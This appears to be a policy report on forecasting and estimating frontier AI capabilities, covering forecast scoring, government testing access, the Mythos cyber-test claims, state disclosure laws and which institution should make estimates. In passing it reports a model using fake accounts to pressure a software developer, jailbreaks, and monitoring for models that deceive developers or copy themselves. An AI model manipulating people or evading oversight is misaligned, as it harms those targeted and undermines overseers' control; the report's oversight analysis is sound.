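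An agency can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the important judgements in advance, expressing each as a number and saying what would count as an error. The Canadian experts could clearly determine the outcomes of 80% of the numerical forecasts. When Mandel and Barnes added the ambiguous ones with partial scores, the average rose only from 0.074 to 0.090. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, argue that the usual objections to scoring are generally unfounded. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a British government website where officials and intelligence staff forecast anonymously and constantly check their accuracy.

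Smith also noted that an estimate may lead the government to prevent the event it predicts, a problem that better wording cannot solve. If an analyst gives an attack a 70% chance and the government deters it, the analyst gets a poor score of 0.49 for a valuable warning. Analysts can partly fix this by giving two probabilities, one if the government acts and one if it does not. Only one of the two can be scored, but over many warnings the analyst would build a record for both kinds.

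The Brier score also penalizes missing a disaster and raising a false alarm equally. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the public would not praise analysts who missed World War III, even if they made no other mistake. Agencies should therefore examine mistakes on the most important questions separately.

### Writing AI questions that can be settled

Stastny and Lehner give a fictional example of how to turn a vague judgement into a question. The judgement in the report is that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence". The question is whether fighting between two named groups will kill at least 100 people within one week, including at least ten on each side, before a set date. An administrator can cancel the question if the news sources named in it cannot settle the answer.

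A question about AI capability has to specify the model, the task, the conditions, the judge and the date. In the invented example, "general capability" is too vague to settle directly, so the analyst writes a question about the proposed new test.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Model | The developer's unreleased model, in its version of 1 January 2027 |
| Task | Finish at least six of ten new software projects that engineers estimate would each take a skilled person 120 to 200 hours |
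| Conditions | The evaluator's own computers; no internet connection; one attempt per project; a fixed computing budget; no human help once the model has the specification |
| Judge | The outside evaluator, using checks it wrote beforehand, with a second named evaluator to settle disputes |
| Date | 31 March 2027 |

The analyst has already calculated a 40% chance that the model will pass the test. This forecast will score 0.36 if the model passes and 0.16 if it fails. If the developer refuses to allow the test, nobody can score the forecast. The analyst should also forecast whether the test will take place, since the developer is more likely to refuse if it expects the model to fail.

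A precise question can be so narrow that it misses what the official cares about. The forecaster who gave a low probability to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 will score well only because of the prize's waiting period. Asking several questions about the same capability, with different tasks and judges, makes it less likely that one rule will decide the whole record.

### When a benchmark wears out

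Many questions about AI name a benchmark, and the benchmark may stop being useful before the question closes. Sarma and colleagues describe this happening to MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, after which many leading models clustered in the high 80s. By then, the answer to a question about which model would score highest depended on a few points. A question about SWE-bench Verified would have had a different problem in 2026, because a high score might have come partly from the model having seen the answers.

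Cancelling questions whose benchmarks have stopped being informative would distort the record. Benchmarks reach that point soonest when models improve faster than expected, so cancelling the questions would remove many of the forecasts that underestimated progress. It is better to settle the original question exactly as written, which still shows whether forecasters predicted the scores, and to pair it from the start with a second question that measures the ability on new tasks. The judge writes these tasks only after the forecasts are in.

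### What scores say about AI forecasters

The four AI results in the 2022 forecasting tournament show how severely the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, the probabilities reported earlier give average scores of 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for AI experts. A forecast of 50% each time would have scored 0.25. However, the four errors had a common cause, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

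The panels of 2025 and 2026 have a mixed record. LEAP's experts again underestimated progress on benchmarks, while AI Digest's participants were close on most benchmarks but far off on revenue. Such short-range questions may not show who can predict well when AI will match people at most work. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can yet score forecasts of that event, and that someone well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be poorly calibrated on vaguer, more distant questions. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

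Forecasts can also affect AI progress. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers adopted that rate as a target. A widely believed forecast of rapid AI progress could similarly attract money and talent, which would help bring that progress about. Its author would then score well partly because the forecast influenced the outcome.

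### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could do some of this forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had an average difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, compared with 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range of late 2025 to early 2028. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in a forecasting contest with several hundred entrants. Models have improved a lot since then, so the best ones may now match superforecasters on these kinds of questions.

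Many ForecastBench questions are about regularly published figures with long histories, such as share prices and temperatures. Forecasters have much less data for questions about an unreleased model. Past AI developments are also a poor test of AI forecasters because their training data may include the outcomes, so an agency should score only forecasts recorded before the event.

An agency could still use AI systems to turn the vague judgements in a report into draft questions, update hundreds of probabilities every day, and collect the evidence needed to settle each question. Analysts rarely have time for this routine work. An AI system could also show an analyst what probability a draft seems to imply, before readers interpret it in different ways.

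Copies of the same model share most of their mistakes, so asking a model ten times is less informative than consulting ten people. Models from different companies may also share many mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. A developer's model might also be biased about that developer's progress. An agency can check for this by having several models and several people answer the same questions, then comparing their errors on questions about each company.

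## Who could make AI capability estimates, and with what access

An agency needs evidence to make estimates of AI capabilities before it can score them. Several bodies in the United States and Britain now test frontier models, but each has access to only some of them, and that access usually depends on a company's agreement.

### Government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American models by agreement with their developers and can download Chinese open-weight models without needing permission. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the DeepSeek models performed worse. That December the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing more than 30 models. The report describes trends across developers, which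 makes it closer to an intelligence estimate than most test reports.

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and other companies agreed to give the US government access to their models for national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. Under the order, developers may let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release, but the order rules out compulsory licensing.

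The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the main role. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), officials were to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting other officials.

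This process leaves out much of what a general estimate would need. It measures only cyber capabilities, and its threshold is not public, whereas the European Union publishes the criteria for its risk categories. It also starts only when a company plans to release a model, so a model the company keeps for its own staff may never be reviewed.

Access also differs between agencies. In April 2026 Anthropic was sharing its Mythos model with more than 40 organisations instead of releasing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model and that CAISI was said to be testing it. It also reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend banks and power plants, did not have access. Anthropic had only briefed the agency.

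In June, the UK institute learned that its access depended on the US government as well as the developer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes how the institute, one of the leading testers of such models, lost access to Mythos. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

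The government did not publish its reason, but officials later said it was a narrow "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) found two other explanations circulating: alarm at what Mythos had done in an NSA test, and a South Korean partner's suspected links to China. These explanations would imply very different things about the model's capabilities. In a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), five senators asked how the administration tells an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which agencies judge models, and whether outside experts may take part. The order's 60-day deadline for setting up the classified process had passed two days earlier.

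### The intelligence agencies' part

In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when artificial general intelligence might arrive, but that the agency was preparing for it. A main aim was to prevent technological surprise. Ellis admitted that intelligence agencies had not monitored technological and economic targets well enough in the past.

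The agencies' most detailed public work on rival developers is a joint advisory on distillation, or training one model on another's answers, that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to MeriTalk, they said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the extraction.

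Distillation is also a routine technique. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told senators in April that major developers use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and that outside researchers use it too. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' stronger claim that copying formed the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. If so, the Chinese models should fall further behind once American companies block the copying. The number of tokens doesn't show how good the models would have been without them. Estimating that would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers, or watching what happens after the companies lose access.

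On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that the force would coordinate federal work so that the United States leads in AI, and would protect and improve American lives. Trump did not specify its powers, actions or oversight. The force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, and public interest and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Neither article mentions estimating AI capabilities.

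### Senator Warner's account of the Mythos test

The best-known claim about a secret government test of AI came from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. On 11 June 2026, he told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

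The hearing was about AI and the economy. Its official page, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research organisations. None was from the NSA, so no witness could confirm or correct what Warner had heard. The remark is good evidence of how Warner understood Rudd, but much weaker evidence of what happened in the test.

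The Economist quoted the remark three days later, and social media users presented it as an NSA announcement of a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned against reading the quotation literally and regretted leaving out caveats. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account (KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the systems together, and Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, though that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. In an update that a user copied to Hacker News, Joshi wrote that a US official thought Warner had misunderstood Rudd, who had spoken of hours and weeks but was describing a security test of internal networks.

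The claim therefore passed from the testers to Rudd, then to Warner, and then to the press before most people saw it. Warner had excellent access, but he was also arguing for compulsory testing before release. Nine days earlier, he had welcomed the NSA's voluntary partnerships with developers (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

On the Admiralty Code, an analyst might grade Warner's wording C4, because he was repeating a conversation and the official's account casts doubt on it. The narrower statement, that testers using Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems within hours, deserves a 2 for credibility rather than a 1, because the two unnamed officials may be the same person, and they and Warner may all have relied on Rudd.

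Even the narrower statement is hard to turn into a judgement of capability, because much depends on whether the testers started inside the networks, how much they helped the model, and whether they could have done the same with an older one. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The NSA could check this by giving equally skilled teams the same amount of time on the same systems, some with Mythos, some with an older model and some with neither. Without such a comparison, the result may be due more to the state of the networks than to Mythos's capability.

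### Evidence inside private companies

Weapons analysts studying foreign governments could compare a rival's missiles with their own government's missiles, which it had paid to test. For AI, private companies hold the best evidence. Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that one challenge for the government is that it is not developing the technology itself.

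Many of those companies are American, which limits what American intelligence agencies can do. The rules on foreign intelligence protect American companies as well as citizens, so the CIA and NSA cannot spy on a developer in San Francisco as they would on a foreign ministry. The FBI can investigate inside the United States, but it needs grounds such as a suspected crime or foreign spying, and wanting to know how good a model is would not be enough. An American agency may therefore try to steal a Chinese developer's test results, but it has to ask an American developer for its results or rely on a law that requires the developer to share them.

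AI companies sometimes disclose capabilities voluntarily. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before making the announcement and saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Britain's cyber security agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

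This is strong evidence that the best unreleased models can help find flaws that specialists had missed. Experts can check such a flaw themselves, as they can a proof, and two companies made such discoveries separately. But neither company named the algorithms or disclosed its methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' researchers contributed or how long the work took. That secrecy seems justified while people still depend on the algorithms. It also means a few officials now know much more than the public about what these models can do.

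The disclosure is a less reassuring model for how governments should learn about capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same internet as everyone else, so they had a strong reason to report the flaws. They would have less reason to report that a model had become very good at AI research, because reporting it would help competitors and might bring new rules.

### What the state laws will reveal

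Three American states have passed laws that require some disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
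| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Allow an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

A safety framework, like the "if-then" commitments that several companies already publish, may contain no test results. When large developers release a new model, California also requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets or security.

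California's law requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the law's most useful provision for tracking unreleased models, but it gets little attention. The public has no right to see the summaries, and the office mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, so it would need specialists to learn much from them.

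Incident reports will reveal a capability only when it happens to be involved in a reportable incident. California's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers. If a company's model found a flaw in widely used cryptography during a test without causing harm, the company would probably not have to report it. New York's faster reporting deadline doesn't help if the event doesn't count as an incident.

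The Illinois audits could reveal more, because auditors may see records that a company would not publish. How much more will depend on whether auditors examine the capability tests or only check that the company followed its own framework. Annual audits are also slow for a field where test results go out of date within months.

### Four possible homes

An intelligence agency, a technical institute, an independent body or the developers themselves could make regular estimates of AI capabilities. The table compares them.

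| | Access | Skill | Speed | Secrecy | Freedom from pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Best on foreign developers; needs consent at home | Strong on cyber operations and codes | Quick warnings, slow agreed estimates | Protects secrets well; outsiders cannot check its work | Exposed to politicians and its own policy aims |
| Technical institute | By agreement, sometimes before release | Strong on testing | Days to months | Can protect company secrets and still publish | Exposed to ministers, and to developers who control access |
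| Independent body | By agreement, often with redactions | Strong, but few staff | Days to months | Good at publishing; little access to classified evidence | Free of ministers; depends on funders and developers |
| Developers | Complete for their own models; poor for rivals' | Strongest | Immediate | Publish only what they choose | Strong commercial interest |

The best argument for an intelligence agency is that it can combine evidence nobody else is allowed to see together. It can compare a Chinese company's public test scores with intercepted messages about its chips and plans, and it can tell a minister about a dangerous capability without telling the public how to use it. The NSA also has classified networks to test models on. An agency's weakness is its limited independence. Clayton oversees the agencies that would judge whether China is ahead and also leads the task force meant to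 keep America ahead. The armed services had a similar stake in the missile gap. ODNI's standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, but the public could not easily tell whether analysts had followed them.

A technical institute can measure capabilities directly. It can run the same test on models from several companies, keep the tasks secret and publish the scores. Companies can also show it material they would never give a competitor. The UK institute has even published results that embarrassed an AI company it depends on, including its report on the fake accounts that Mythos 5 used to pressure a software developer. But the UK institute and CAISI both belong to governments that want their AI industries to succeed. When CAISI released its DeepSeek comparison, the commerce secretary presented it as proof of American dominance, which gave readers abroad a reason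 to discount the finding even though it may well have been correct.

An independent body has no product to sell or government policy to defend, and it can report on models from any country. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organizations other than the developers evaluate capabilities. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor that would not answer to any single country. They designed it to detect loss of control, but it could also track capabilities. They consider steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable single step.

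Independence is much less useful without access, as METR found when Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from its published assessment. Bollinger and colleagues rate it as hard for outsiders to detect an AI system making unexpected connections or copying itself to other computers, but easy if regulators give them access to the data. Compulsory access could therefore help an independent body more than better analysts would. Not everyone in the industry opposes compulsion. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June order by proposing compulsory testing by third parties.

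Developers are the first to learn what a new model can do, because they can watch it improve during training, test it with the best tools and see how their own engineers use it. Nobody else could have reported the cryptographic weaknesses so early. Sarma and colleagues also consider developers best placed to track how much AI is automating AI research, but they warn that each company may hesitate to share such figures while its rivals keep theirs secret. Requiring every company to report in a common format would reduce this problem, but companies would still have a stake in the results. Developers also cannot compare their unreleased models with those of their competitors.

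A technical institute seems best placed to make the estimate, provided that a law gives it access to unreleased models and protects its right to publish. It has more of the relevant skill than a general intelligence agency and can handle more secrets than a charity. The intelligence agencies would supply evidence about foreign developers, and the companies would supply their records. An independent body would score the forecasts, because the institute might be lenient in scoring its own. If access remains voluntary, an institute has little advantage over METR, which is more independent of ministers.

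In the hypothetical example, the analyst needs ten new projects run on the evaluator's own computers. The developer could run a similar test tomorrow, but few people would trust the result. The NSA's process would not help, since ordinary software projects are not a cyber capability and the company may never release the model. An institute or an independent evaluator could run the test well, but today either would have to ask the developer for access, and the developer could refuse. With a legal right to test the model, the official could get the answer within weeks.

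### Whether an intelligence framing feeds rivalry

Some people would object to giving intelligence agencies a large part in making these estimates. Agencies usually study adversaries, so their estimates tend to focus on who is ahead. Ellis described AI to The Washington Times as a race with China to build, protect and govern it faster. Mitre warned the subcommittee that a quest for superiority in AI "risks triggering rather than deterring conflict". The missile gap gives reason to fear that a government could cut safety testing because a secret estimate wrongly put a rival close to a breakthrough. Outsiders would have no chance to find the mistake.

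The usual reply is that rivals will make such judgements anyway, and that inaccurate ones are more dangerous than accurate ones. Better intelligence ended the belief in a missile gap and made arms control agreements possible. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, relied on their own satellites to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

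This reply is only partly convincing for AI. Satellites could count launchers, but they can't measure a model's capabilities, and a company can copy a model without leaving a visible trace. An accurate estimate may also show that the rival really is close, which could lead both sides to speed up.

Governments can still use these methods without treating AI as a contest between countries. Source grading and probability scores work as well on an American model as on a Chinese one. An institute could estimate what the best models can do, scrutinize its own country's models as closely as foreign ones, and publish whatever would not help an attacker. Institutes in different countries could run the same tests and compare results. The intelligence agencies would then contribute evidence about China but would not choose which question the estimates address.
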